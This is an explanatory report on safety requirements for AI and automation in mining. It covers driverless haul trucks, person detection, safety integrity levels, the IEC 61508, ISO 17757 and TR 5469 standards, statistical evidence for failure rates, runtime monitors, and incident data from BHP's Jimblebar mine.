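# Requirements for safety-critical AI in mining: reliability, explainability and human oversight

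## AI in mines and how its safety requirements are written

Mines use automated systems, some of which include artificial intelligence, to drive haul trucks, steer drills and bulldozers, detect people near moving machines, and forecast rockfalls and gas. One program may have sole control of a truck weighing several hundred tonnes, while another only suggests a likely cause on an incident form. *Safety Concept and Architecture for Autonomous Haulage System in Mining* (Ishimoto and Hamada, 2020) lists lower labour costs, longer operating hours and better assignment of vehicles as commercial reasons for automating haulage. Mining companies also automate it for safety, since a truck with an empty cab cannot injure its driver. However, Ishimoto and Hamada write that safety in a manned mine rests largely on site managers, fleet controllers, machine operators and field workers, and that an unmanned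 machine has to take over some of their safety work. A safety requirement states which part of that work the system must do and how well it must do it.

The label "AI" is not much help in writing a safety requirement. According to Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026), China had 1,066 "intelligent" coal mines at the end of 2025, a label broad enough to include remote control and conventional automation. The source of a system's behaviour matters more for safety. Engineers may have written the behaviour as rules, such as "brake if an object is within 40 metres", which another engineer can read and check. Or it may come from a learned component, which is software trained on data. An inspector can learn very little about a learned component's behaviour by reading the code, because nobody wrote that behaviour down, so the evidence has to come mainly from tests.

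### What runs on rules and what is learned

Driverless haulage is the best-known use, and most of its traffic control is rule-based. An autonomous haulage system consists of driverless trucks and the maps, positioning, radio network and control room that direct them. Burns and Parfenov (2004), in *Permission system for controlling interaction between autonomous vehicles in mining operation*, patented a way to keep the trucks apart. The control system divides the mine into zones, and a truck may move within a zone under parameters fixed in advance. Hamada and Saito describe a Hitachi Construction Machinery system based on railway signalling. Where two routes merge, the control system gives only one truck permission to use the shared stretch. Excavators and other vehicles with human drivers carry satellite receivers and radios so that the control room can track them.

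Dispatching, the choice of which shovel a truck visits next, is often simpler still. *Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum-inspired Adaptive Direct Policy Guidance for Truck Dispatching* (2025), which proposes a learned dispatcher, describes fixed pairings of trucks and shovels as the dominant practice in open-pit mines.

Mining trucks use machine learning to interpret sensor data. They carry radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and a cloud of dust can reflect those pulses much as a solid object does. Caterpillar says that its trucks once stopped nearly 200 times a day for dust, and that machine learning has improved to the point where they no longer slow down for it. Fewer false stops are a real gain, but a learned component now determines which reflections the truck ignores. Assessing that component requires evidence of how often it dismisses a real obstacle as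 dust, as well as how far false stops have fallen.

Autonomous systems may be shifting from rules towards machine learning. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) reports a 2019 survey across several industries in which only 12% of the autonomous systems used machine learning. EACON's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) describes the Chinese supplier's move towards "end-to-end" algorithms, in which a trained model handles everything from sensor data to driving decisions. Machine learning would then be used for much more than recognising obstacles.

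Other machines automate part of their work cycle. A drill can move to planned coordinates and bore a hole, a semi-autonomous dozer can repeat passes set by a remote operator, and a longwall, the machine that shears coal along an underground face, can follow a programmed cut. Most of these tasks use rules written by engineers. Underground loaders are harder to automate because every heap of broken rock is different. *Autonomous loading of ore piles with Load-Haul-Dump machines using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared two learned controllers with a rule-based one and with remote human operation on scaled-down rock piles. The learned controllers moved the bucket along smoother curves. The study also tested them with false readings of the pile's slope, which is close to what a safety assessor would ask for.

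Person detection can use fixed rules or trained neural networks. In tag systems, workers carry radio tags, and the software checks whether their distance from a machine is within a set limit. These systems don't protect a visitor without a tag. Camera systems usually rely on a neural network trained on pictures of people, and can miss someone who looks unlike those pictures. At an open-pit coal mine in Shuozhou, nine autonomous trucks run on a network that also supports collision prevention and worker location tracking, according to Xinhua's *Autonomous electric trucks drive China's shift to smart, green mining*.

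For ground failure and gas, the basic alarm is again a rule that sounds a siren when a sensor reading passes a limit. Learned components combine many readings to forecast trouble before any single limit is passed. Reuters' *China's CiDi eyes overseas sales of autonomous mining machines this year* (2026) illustrates the need, reporting that a gas explosion killed 82 workers at a coal mine in Shanxi in May 2026. Global Times' *China to accelerate AI, robot use in high-risk coal mines* (2026) describes a national plan for more AI in dangerous underground work, and Khorrami, in *China's Other Minerals Monopoly*, lists slope monitoring among the tasks of AI models in mines. However, plans and lists of tasks are weak evidence that forecasts work, and *Future Mining* (2026) only proposes a design for learned early hazard detection.

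### Systems that act, warn or advise

A system acts when its output moves or stops a machine. No one checks the output for errors before the machine responds, so the requirement has to limit how often the system fails dangerously and specify what the machine does when it cannot continue operating.

A warning system alerts a person who must then respond, so the protection it gives depends on both the detector and the response. Suppose, for illustration, that the detector catches 99% of dangerous situations and workers respond in time to 80% of its alarms. The system then protects people in about 79% of those situations, and a perfect detector would raise that only to 80%. Requirements for a warning system therefore have to cover how early the alarm comes, how often it is false (people stop heeding an alarm that is usually wrong) and whether workers know what to do.

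A system is advisory when someone has time to weigh its output before deciding. In British Safety Council's *High-stakes AI*, Pulkit Parikh of the software vendor VelocityEHS describes his company's assistant, which suggests hazard types, root causes and corrective actions for incident reports. Users can override all of its suggestions, and Parikh wants workplaces to reward people who question them rather than approve them automatically. But he is describing his own company's product, and being able to override a suggestion doesn't show that users do. An advisory system needs a record of what it recommended and why, and some check that users sometimes disagree with it.

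The same software can move between these roles. A slope forecast is advice while a geotechnical engineer reads it at a desk. It becomes a warning if the mine connects it to a siren, and an action if it closes a road to driverless trucks. The requirement therefore has to apply to the use, and a change of use calls for a new assessment. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a system of several AI agents for mine operations. Its access checks and audit logs are active, but its health and safety rules exist only as a specification and do not yet block anything at run time. For now, the configured level of autonomy determines whether a risky matter reaches a human. Raising that level would turn advice into action with no independent layer of safety rules to check it.

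### How many machines there are

Komatsu says it launched the first commercial autonomous haulage system in 2008 and reached its 1,000th "ultra-class" truck in April 2026, according to Power Progress' *Komatsu reaches autonomous mining milestone* (2026). The widest independent count is from the market research firm GlobalData, whose *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) lists 5,684 autonomous haul trucks at surface mines worldwide in July 2026, 3,843 of them in China. A year earlier the firm counted 3,832, according to GlobeNewswire's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector* (2025). Both totals include "autonomous-ready" trucks, which may still have a driver, so they overstate how many of the trucks GlobalData tracks run without one.

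GlobalData's worldwide figure probably does not include every autonomous truck. EACON estimates that about 6,000 were active in China at the end of June 2026, which is more than GlobalData counts for the whole world. This is the company's own estimate, and it supports its claim to more than half the market. EACON's counts of its own trucks also differ. Its June results give over 3,100 active trucks, but a July press release, *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia* (EACON, 2026), gives "over 2,500" automated trucks. Its rival CiDi claimed a fleet of more than 1,700 in July, and *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales* (Gonzalez, 2026) gives an August figure that counts shipments rather than trucks at work. A Chinese coal industry official quoted by Xinhua put the number of autonomous vehicles in the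 country's open-pit coal mines at 88 in 2020 and more than 4,000 in 2025. The fleet is growing very fast by every count, but its size in China is uncertain by a couple of thousand trucks.

Autonomous equipment is still a small part of mining. Robarts (2025), in *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites*, reports GlobalData's estimate that autonomous, autonomous-ready and remote-controlled machines made up 4.2% of trucks, surface drills and underground loaders, up from less than 1% in 2020. Ten mines held 30% of these machines. By contrast, Nordqvist (2026), in *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines*, reports that about 90% of Rio Tinto's haul trucks in Western Australia are autonomous. Many sites use both driverless and crewed vehicles. Yicai Global's *UK's MMD Allies With CiDi* describes a Chinese coal mine where 56 driverless trucks worked alongside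 roughly 500 crewed vehicles, whose occupants may at some point have to get out onto the road.

### A truck that must stop for a person

If a fitter walks onto a haul road from a broken-down pickup as a driverless truck approaches, the truck must stop. Stopping is a safety function, an action the system must perform to keep a hazard from causing harm. The function fails if the sensors don't detect the fitter, the software doesn't treat the signal as an obstacle, the control system doesn't command the brakes, or the brakes don't hold the truck.

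When a machine cannot continue safely, it must enter a safe state. For a haul truck, this usually means stopped, with the brakes on, and unable to restart by itself. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, describe an "exception" mode in which a truck applies all its brakes. They also recount a 2019 case in which a reversing truck stopped when it lost its radio link, stayed still for a time after coverage returned, and then backed into a parked truck. Because the truck moved again, the first stop would have done little to protect a fitter standing in its path. The company's chief executive denied any failure of the autonomous system, but Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think a communications error played some part.

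Whether the truck can stop in time depends on its operating conditions, the stated weather, roads, light, traffic and network coverage within which someone has shown it to be safe. The stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes bite and a the deceleration. At 40 km/h, with a delay of one second and an assumed deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the truck needs about 32 metres. If a wet road halves the deceleration, it needs about 52. The sensors must pick out the fitter from farther away than that, or the truck must go slower: at 25 km/h the wet-road distance falls to about 23 metres. Khorrami gives the sensors on the cabless trucks at the Yimin mine a range of up to 40 metres in darkness and dust. That would do for the dry road in this example but not for the wet one at the higher speed, though those trucks have their own speeds and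 brakes.

Braking can also be dangerous in some conditions. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite a truck that lost traction in 2016 on a road that a water cart had just sprayed. It braked heavily, slid about 20 metres and stopped about 4 metres outside its lane. They suggest that emergency braking during a slide may not be the best response. A requirement to "stop for people" needs to specify a speed, a road surface and a detection distance.

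Nordqvist points out that mines have one advantage over public roads. The company controls the routes, the traffic rules and who may enter, so it can do better than rely on the truck for safety. Safety law uses the hierarchy of controls, which ranks removing a hazard first, then engineering barriers, then procedures and training. For the fitter, the best control is closing the road to trucks before anyone steps onto it. Earth banks, locked gates and automatic braking come next. Radio calls and give-way rules come last because they depend on people remembering them under pressure.

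The ranking affects how reliably the truck has to stop. If people enter the path of trucks ten times a year and the stopping function fails once in a hundred times, the mine can expect a truck to fail to stop about once in ten years. If people enter only once a year, the expected rate falls to about once in a hundred years with the same truck. Engineers grade the reliability still needed by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4.

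### Three properties as questions for a test

Reliability is measured by how often the truck fails to stop for a person within its stated operating conditions. A mine can estimate this by staging encounters with dummies and counting the failures. If the truck stops in all of n independent trials, the failure rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 trials without a failure support a claim of less than 1% and not much stronger. That claim holds only for conditions like those of the trials. Caterpillar's *Cat® Minestar™ Command for Hauling Manages the Autonomous Ecosystem* (2024) cites 8.6 billion tonnes hauled with no reported injuries. This is encouraging, but tonnage does not measure how often a person stood in front of a truck.

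Explainability has two tests, one for workers and one for inspectors. Workers need to predict what the truck will do, so testers can show drivers and fitters a series of situations, ask what happens next and score the answers. Inspectors need to check why the truck acted as it did, so the second test is whether someone outside the company can establish from the records what the sensors registered, how the software classified it and what triggered the brakes or prevented them from being applied. An inspector can trace a rule-based decision to a line that an engineer wrote, but may be able to trace a learned component's decision only to a score. The inspector will therefore also need to know how that component performed in tests on similar scenes.

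Human oversight requires that a named person can notice a problem, understand it and stop or correct the system in time. To prevent a collision, all of those steps and the braking must be finished before impact. CiDi told Reuters that one operator can monitor around 100 trucks, which comes to 36 seconds per truck per hour if attention were spread evenly. A truck at 40 km/h travels 11 metres per second. On those numbers, the remote operator cannot be relied on to save the fitter but may well have time to suspend the fleet when rain sets in, so an oversight requirement has to specify which hazards it covers.

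The manufacturer must show that the truck stops under stated conditions, and the mine operator (the company running the site, not the person in the control room) must show that its roads and traffic stay within those conditions. The fitter must be able to tell whether it is safe to step out, and the inspector must be able to check everyone else's evidence. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues argue that existing standards and guidance neglect how people and automation fit together, and want mines to require every vendor to provide a plan for this. Guidance alone cannot compel mines to do so. The Global Mining Guidelines Group's *Guideline for the Implementation of Autonomous Systems in Mining* states that compliance is "entirely voluntary".

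## Functional safety standards and learned software

The main standard for functional safety is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission publishes for electronic and programmable control systems in any industry. Engineers use it to turn a hazard, such as a truck hitting someone, into a requirement that a manufacturer can build to and an assessor can check. Road vehicles and railways have standards that adapt it to their own hazards, according to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), an expert report from the US National Academies. Engineers developed these standards for software that people write line by line, and trained software fits them badly.

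### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

Engineers begin by listing the ways a machine could hurt someone. They estimate how likely and how severe each one is, then compare the result with the tolerable risk, the level people accept in that setting. The National Academies say engineers cannot set this level alone, because it takes a dialogue with companies, regulators and the public. If the risk is too high, IEC 61508 ranks the remedies much as the hierarchy of controls does. Safety functions belong to the middle step, guards and protective devices.

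The safety function protecting the fitter on the haul road might be "When a person is in the truck's path, stop before reaching them and stay stopped." Someone must then decide how often it may fail. Suppose, for illustration, that people enter the paths of a mine's 100 driverless trucks ten times a year in total, that every missed stop kills one person, and that the mine tolerates one such death in 200 years. The function may then fail at most once in 2,000 entries. If locked gates cut the entries to one a year, it may fail at most once in 200.

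The safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade based on such a figure. IEC 61508 has two SIL scales, one for functions used at most once a year and one for functions used frequently or continuously.

| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour, in frequent or continuous use | Chance of failing when needed, in rare use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
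| 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

In the example, each truck meets a person about once in ten years, so the scale for rare use applies. The mine needs SIL 3 without the gates and SIL 2 with them. But the same sensors and brakes must also handle other vehicles and fallen rock continuously throughout every shift, so the calculations later in this section use the hourly scale.

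Hardware fails at random as parts wear out, and engineers can estimate the failure rate from component data. Software doesn't wear out, but a programming mistake causes a systematic failure, which follows from its cause every time until somebody changes the design or the way of working. Engineers can't estimate the rate of such mistakes from component data, so IEC 61508 supplements its numerical targets with methods for preventing and finding mistakes, such as coding rules, reviews and structured tests. These methods become stricter as the SIL rises.

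Verification follows the same chain in reverse. Each requirement has a corresponding piece of design, the code that implements it, and a test. An assessor can take the requirement "stay stopped", find the lines of code that hold the brakes on, and ask for the test that exercised them. Engineers also try to keep protective measures from interfering with one another so they can check each one separately.

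### Four ways to look for hazards

The whole chain depends on the first list. If nobody thinks of a hazard, it gets no safety function and no SIL.

Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, compared four ways of drawing up that list. Maules Creek Coal had to provide the study under a safety undertaking that followed an incident in April 2018, according to the NSW Government's *New report explores automation risk in mining*. The University of Queensland carried out the study, and the state's mining regulator published it.

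The researchers held three one-day workshops in 2021, each with eight or nine people from industry. One dealt with driverless haulage, one with an automated longwall and one with a remotely controlled coal processing plant. Each group tried all four methods, spending about 75 minutes on each.

| Method | What the group does | Ease of learning (out of 5) | Effectiveness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
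| Preliminary hazard analysis (HAZID) | Discusses unwanted events, their causes and their consequences | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| Failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) | Takes each component and asks how it could fail and what would follow | 3.63 | 3.70 |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Draws who controls what, then asks what happens if a command is missing, wrong, early or late | 3.25 | 3.83 |
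| Strategies analysis for enhancing resilience (SAfER) | Asks what people need to notice and which shortcuts or habits they might follow | 3.50 | 3.96 |

In the fitter's case, FMECA would probably reveal a broken lidar. STPA would reveal a stop command that arrives too late even though every part works. SAfER might reveal that the fitter copies a colleague who has walked in front of these trucks for years without trouble. These different hazards fit the study's main conclusion that no single method is enough. Hassall and colleagues suggest drawing the control diagram first, then using HAZID for existing systems or a mix of STPA and FMECA for new ones, and adding a refined SAfER.

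The scores are much weaker evidence than the conclusion. They record what participants thought of each method, and the highest and lowest effectiveness scores differ by only a quarter of a point. The researchers did not collect the follow-up survey from the haulage workshop, so the scores come from at most 17 people in the other two workshops. SAfER scored highest, but its ratings varied the most, and none of the groups completed a SAfER analysis.

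A better test would count how many known hazards each method finds. McCormack and Read, in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, did this for STPA and three other methods, and STPA had the highest hit rate against a benchmark analysis. But they studied manual work, and only one analyst used each method, so the analyst's skill may explain part of the result. There is a reasonable case for using STPA on driverless machines because it covers accidents in which no component fails, but the evidence doesn't justify making any one of the four methods compulsory.

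### What ISO 17757 adds for mines

IEC 61508 contains nothing specific to haul roads. The standard for driverless mining machines is ISO 17757, *Earth-moving machinery and mining — Autonomous and semi-autonomous machine system safety* (2019), which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2024. It applies on the surface and underground, and covers the machine and its supporting systems and infrastructure. It excludes ordinary remote control, which has a separate standard. National law determines whether a mine has to follow ISO 17757.

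The 2019 text replaced ISO's 2017 edition, which had the same scope and shows how the standard works. The earlier edition requires a documented risk assessment and a way to stop every machine from a safe distance. The control room must be able to stop all the machines under its control at once. If the risk assessment shows a need, people in the field must have a separate stop device. After either kind of stop, a machine may move again only when an operator intervenes. Suppliers should state the expected and maximum delay before the brakes engage, which is part of the delay an inspector needs for the stopping-distance formula.

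The edition also allows machines to drive themselves only inside a designated zone, where an access control system governs who and what may enter. Each machine must show its mode, and the recommended signals are a flashing blue light for autonomous and a flashing green light for manual. ISO lists four kinds of perception failure: missing an object or detecting it late, detecting an object that isn't there, getting an object's position wrong, and misclassifying an object.

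The 2017 edition defines a "safe state" as any condition with an acceptable level of risk, whether or not the machine is moving. A machine that has stopped and needs an operator's action to resume is in a "halted state", which is the safe state the fitter needs. The restart rule applies to stops that a person commands, but in the 2019 collision described earlier, the truck stopped because it had lost its radio link and later moved off again. A mine should therefore ask its supplier whether every kind of stop, including a stop for lost communications, leads to the halted state.

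ISO 17757 does not assign a SIL to the stopping function. The 2017 text requires safety-related controls to meet "the appropriate functional safety performance level", with IEC 61508 and three other standards as examples, and the risk assessment must determine which level is appropriate. ISO (2021) has guidance on machine learning in the same kind of risk assessment, but only for systems designed to act within specific limits. The mining industry's guideline, GMG's *System Safety for Autonomous Mining* (2021), has a separate section on machine learning. A mine that follows ISO 17757 closely may therefore still have to work out how to judge a trained detector.

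### Why trained software fits badly

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the unchanged Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, gives the clearest account of the difficulty. The first problem is the missing specification. Instead of writing requirements for a person detector, engineers choose example images and a loss function, the formula that scores its errors during training. An assessor cannot identify which part of the software handles people kneeling beside a wheel, because no separate part does.

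Training data determine how a model behaves, so a gap in the data weakens the protection it provides. A detector trained without images of kneeling people may still recognise one, but it cannot be relied on to do so. An engineer can add a rule for one hazard to written code and test it separately, but adding images of kneeling people to a model's training data may also change how it responds to people in raincoats, so the manufacturer has to test everything again. Conditions at the mine can also drift away from the training data as the pit deepens or the dust changes colour.

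The usual measures of software testing are also much less useful for neural networks. Testers of ordinary programs can check that they have exercised every branch of the code, and the branches correspond roughly to the cases in the specification. In a neural network, every image passes through much the same arithmetic, so testers who have run all of it still know almost nothing about which situations their tests covered.

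A trained model normally gives the same output each time it receives the same input. If it classifies a fitter in a grey jacket as dust in a particular light, it will do so again in the same conditions, on every truck with the same software. This is a systematic failure in the sense of IEC 61508, and a second copy of the same detector would not prevent it. The standard addresses systematic failures by prescribing methods for writing and checking code, but this mistake comes from what the model learned. People therefore measure these failures with error rates, much as they would for hardware that wears out, although the errors don't occur at random.

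The National Academies illustrate the gap with ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition test on which a 5% error rate is considered excellent, whereas critical subsystems may need failure rates below one in a billion. The contrast is fair in spirit, but ImageNet errors are counted per picture and SIL failure rates per hour. A truck that processes ten pictures a second has 36,000 chances an hour to detect the same fitter, so one missed picture matters little. The danger is that the detector misses a person in every picture until it is too late to brake, and an average error rate over unrelated photographs doesn't measure that risk.

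### What the AI documents propose

TR 5469 classifies systems partly by how they use AI. At level A1, the AI takes part in an automatic safety decision, as when a trained detector triggers the brakes. Level A2 covers AI inside the safety system that makes no such decision, for example in diagnostics. Levels B1 and B2 cover AI that engineers use only while developing the safety system. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, such as a traffic planner that changes how often trucks meet people. At level D, the AI cannot affect the safety function because the two are kept separate.

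The other axis is how well engineers can check the technology. Class I software can meet existing functional safety standards. Class II cannot meet them fully, but extra methods can compensate. For Class III, the report, published in 2024, identifies no adequate methods. A single product may span several classes. For example, the ordinary code libraries that run a neural network can be in Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be in Class II or III.

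A detector that counts people near a crusher for a weekly report may need only separation from the controls. One that triggers the brakes is at level A1 and needs the full set of extra evidence. The scheme also allows only offline training at every level except D, so a detector that controls brakes should not keep learning during operation.

For Class II the extra evidence comes largely from the data. For each dangerous situation in the hazard analysis, the developer checks whether the data contain it, cover its reasonable variations and include enough different examples. The developer also checks whether the output stays stable under small changes that a person would consider irrelevant. For the fitter, the test images would have to include people standing, crouching and partly hidden, in dust, rain and darkness, and at the distances from which the truck can still stop. Aviation regulators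 are developing comparable checks under the name "learning assurance".

These questions let an inspector examine a claim such as "the detector is 98% accurate". They don't show that the list of situations is complete, which again depends on the hazard analysis. A heat map can help explain a single decision by showing which pixels influenced it, but TR 5469 warns that understanding one part of a network doesn't justify confidence in the rest.

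The report contains information and advice, so a supplier cannot certify a truck against it. Its successor is TS 22440, a technical specification in three parts. Part 1 joined the work programme in May 2024, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. It will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft in 2026, and the last step recorded in the ISO/IEC catalogue is the close of comments on 11 April. A mine that buys a system now shouldn't accept a claim of compliance with TS 22440 that is based on a draft.

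Carmakers have more standards to draw on. Their main functional safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate, such as when a working camera cannot see through dust. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) shows how a third document, ISO/PAS 8800, links the two by assigning specific safety requirements to the AI system. Mining suppliers could divide the work in the same way, although they would still need evidence from mine roads. Railways are more cautious. The planned changes described in *Railway Applications*, a draft amendment to the railway software standard, include guidance on AI in areas that are not safety-critical.

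### How many clean hours a claim needs

If nobody can inspect a trained system line by line, an obvious alternative is to run it for a long time and count the failures. The 3/n rule for staged trials works for running hours too. Suppose a function fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing no failure in n hours is then

P(no failures) = e^(−λn)

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). This chance is 5% when λn is about 3, so after n hours with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n per hour. To show fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, the threshold for SIL 2, a manufacturer needs about 3 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure.

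A fleet of 100 trucks, each working 6,000 hours a year, produces 600,000 truck-hours a year. It would need five years without a dangerous failure to show the failure rate required for SIL 2, 50 years for SIL 3 and 500 years for SIL 4. A single dangerous failure would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of truck-hours, and extend the SIL 2 period to nearly eight years.

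The software also has to stay unchanged throughout that time. With ordinary code, a manufacturer can argue that a change to the operator's screen does not affect braking, and so still count the hours already collected. That argument is much harder to make for a retrained detector, because new training data can alter any of its responses. Going five years without an update is also undesirable for safety, because an update may repair a known fault.

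Pooling hours across fleets would help in principle, but the trucks come from competing suppliers, run different software versions and work under different conditions. If all 5,684 trucks in GlobalData's count for July 2026 ran identical software for 6,000 hours a year, they would accumulate 34 million hours annually, enough for SIL 3. At that rate, a supplier with a thousand trucks on one version could reach 3 million hours in six months, which is a good reason to require suppliers to report hours and failures separately for each version.

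Fortescue's record shows what can be inferred from a large total that is not broken down. In 2019, a truck reversed into a parked one at the company's Christmas Creek mine in Western Australia. *Fortescue calms autonomous concern* reports that chief executive Elizabeth Gaines responded by saying its autonomous trucks had "safely travelled over 24.7 million kilometres" since 2012. At an assumed average speed of 20 km/h over the hours worked, that distance represents about 1.24 million hours. With no injuries, the upper bound on the injury rate is 3 divided by 1.24 million, or about 2.4 per million hours.

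That bound, 2.4 per million hours, is within the SIL 1 range and short of SIL 2. The assumed speed hardly affects this conclusion, since the bound is 3.6 at 30 km/h and 1.2 at 10 km/h. The record would reach the SIL 2 threshold only if the average speed were about 8 km/h. For a fleet of 100 trucks, a rate of 2.4 per million hours would mean about three injuries every two years. The true rate may be far lower, but the distance driven is not enough on its own to show that.

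This record is also hard to compare to a SIL for a more basic reason, which is that a SIL applies to a safety function, whereas a record without injuries reflects everything that kept people from harm, including fences, road rules and luck. Like Caterpillar's tonnage, the distance doesn't measure how often a person stood in front of a truck. The total also covers at least six years, and any software changes in that time make it even weaker evidence for the latest version. Fortescue's claim is reasonable evidence that its whole operation did not often injure people, but little evidence of whether a truck would have stopped for the fitter.

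Staged tests can address that question much faster because the testers arrange each encounter with a person or dummy. A run of 3,000 encounters without a missed stop supports a failure rate below one in 1,000, the threshold for SIL 3 on the scale for rarely used safety functions. At ten encounters a day, this takes 300 days, or less if several trucks share the testing. The encounters have to differ, because a trained detector that recognises a dummy in one position will keep recognising it there, and the repeats add almost no evidence. Testers need to draw the positions, clothing, light, dust and approach speeds from the conditions that people will meet at the mine.

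Simulation can add many more cases, including ones too dangerous to stage. TR 5469 treats the simulator itself as something to validate, with physical tests that show whether its results match reality. For a person detector in a mine, the main difficulty is likely to be simulating dust realistically. If the simulated dust is unrealistic, a million simulated encounters would give a precise estimate that doesn't apply to a real mine.

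### Whether architecture can carry the proof

Many safety engineers would argue that developers should put a simpler system around the learned component and prove that system safe to SIL 2, rather than try to prove the component itself safe. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) cites designs in which a supervisory layer takes over when the main autonomy fails and keeps the vehicle in a minimal risk condition.

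TR 5469 describes three such arrangements. In the first, a runtime system monitors the learned component and switches to a conventional backup, or cuts the power, when it detects a problem. In the second, a supervisor restricts the component to a safe range of actions. In the third, several redundant models perform the same task, and the system combines their answers or takes a vote.

Suppose a learned driving system makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and a monitor misses one in 1,000 of those errors. If the two fail independently, a dangerous error gets through once in a million hours. To support the first figure, the developer needs roughly 3,000 hours without a dangerous error, which a fleet of 100 trucks collects in two days. To support the second, the developer needs 3,000 successful trials of the monitor. Demonstrating the combined rate directly would take the same fleet five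 years.

The method works well for some hazards. A monitor can compare a truck's speed with the road's limit, its position with the edge of the permitted zone, and the age of the last radio message with a maximum. All three are measured quantities with limits that an engineer can specify. The monitor can be ordinary code developed with the methods of IEC 61508, and it can block a command for 60 km/h on a 40 km/h road without any information about why the learned component issued it. If safety depends only on the monitor blocking such commands, the learned component needs much less proof.

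The monitor must act early enough for the truck to stop in time. A loaded truck keeps moving after its speed command drops to zero, so the limit must leave room for braking on the actual surface. TR 5469 points to control theory for calculating such limits, though the results tend to be cautious. The truck must also be able to reach the safe state, and hard braking on a slippery road doesn't guarantee that it will.

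Detecting people is much harder to monitor, because the monitor itself has to detect whether a person is there. A simple rule that stops the truck for any lidar return within 40 metres would be easy to check, but it would bring back the false stops for dust that Caterpillar used machine learning to remove. If the learned component can override the rule, the fitter's safety again depends on that component.

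A monitor could instead check whether the current scene resembles the training data, and slow the truck if it doesn't. This is a sensible extra layer, but a camera image contains so many values that resemblance is hard to define, and trained models can be wrong while reporting high confidence. The monitor may itself be a trained model, which then needs its own safety evidence.

A different type of sensor is more promising. Radar penetrates dust better than lidar does, so a rule could let the truck ignore a lidar return as dust only if the radar also detects nothing solid. Radar and lidar work on different physical principles, so they should share fewer weaknesses than two networks trained on the same pictures. TR 5469 lists other ways to make redundant systems differ, including separate teams, training data and labelling rules. These all reduce the chance of shared failures, but using them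 doesn't establish how large that chance is.

Even a small weakness shared by the learned system and its monitor can greatly increase the combined rate of dangerous errors. If 1% of the learned system's dangerous errors in the earlier example came from conditions that also defeat the monitor, such as a person hidden from every sensor, the combined rate would rise from one to about 11 per million hours, which is too high even for SIL 1. To rule out a shared portion of more than one in 1,000 from ordinary operation, the developer would have to see the monitor catch 3,000 natural errors in a row. At one error per 1,000 hours, this would take 3 million hours, the same amount of operation that the monitor was supposed to make unnecessary.

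Engineers can shorten that wait only with other evidence, such as a physical reason why the two sensors fail in different conditions, or staged tests that concentrate on scenes where the learned component has already failed. Random trials are not enough, since most will be easy for both. A supplier that relies on a monitor for person detection should therefore test the monitor and the learned component on the same difficult scenes and publish how often both miss the same person. The supplier should include this rate and the list of scenes in the system's assurance case, and measure the rate again after each retraining.

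## Driverless trucks at Jimblebar and a collision on a wet road

A runtime monitor can enforce a limit only on something the system measures. At Jimblebar, BHP's iron ore mine in Western Australia, the driverless trucks could not detect a wet road before they drove onto it. In November 2017, Jimblebar became BHP's first site to use only driverless trucks, according to Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub*. The mine's records are unusually detailed evidence of how automation affects safety. They also show how often wet roads had caused trouble before March 2019, when one driverless truck slid into the path of another in heavy rain.

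### What the incident study counted

*From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022, *World Safety Journal*) compared incidents with human-driven and driverless haul trucks at one mine from the 2014 to the 2018 financial year, while the mine was switching to driverless trucks. The article does not name the mine, but *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023) identifies it as Jimblebar. The rate for all haul trucks fell from 589 incidents per million driving hours in the first year to 51 in the last, a drop of 91%.

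Pascoe and colleagues read incident descriptions from the mine's safety database and sorted them by hand. The records cover a very wide range of incidents, including sore backs, damaged refuelling hoses and ore tipped on the wrong pile. Of the 1,223 records they coded, 998 involved a haul truck, 566 of them human-driven and 432 driverless. The largest group of driverless-truck incidents, 190 in all, involved trucks leaving their assigned lane. A human driver who drifts a metre on an empty road probably leaves no record, so the totals for the two kinds of truck are not quite comparable.

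The comparison was harder because a first search for health and safety records missed many driverless-truck incidents, which staff had filed under "financial" impacts. When nobody is in the cab, a crash can seem to be only a repair expense. Counting only the records marked "safety" therefore makes automation look safer than it is.

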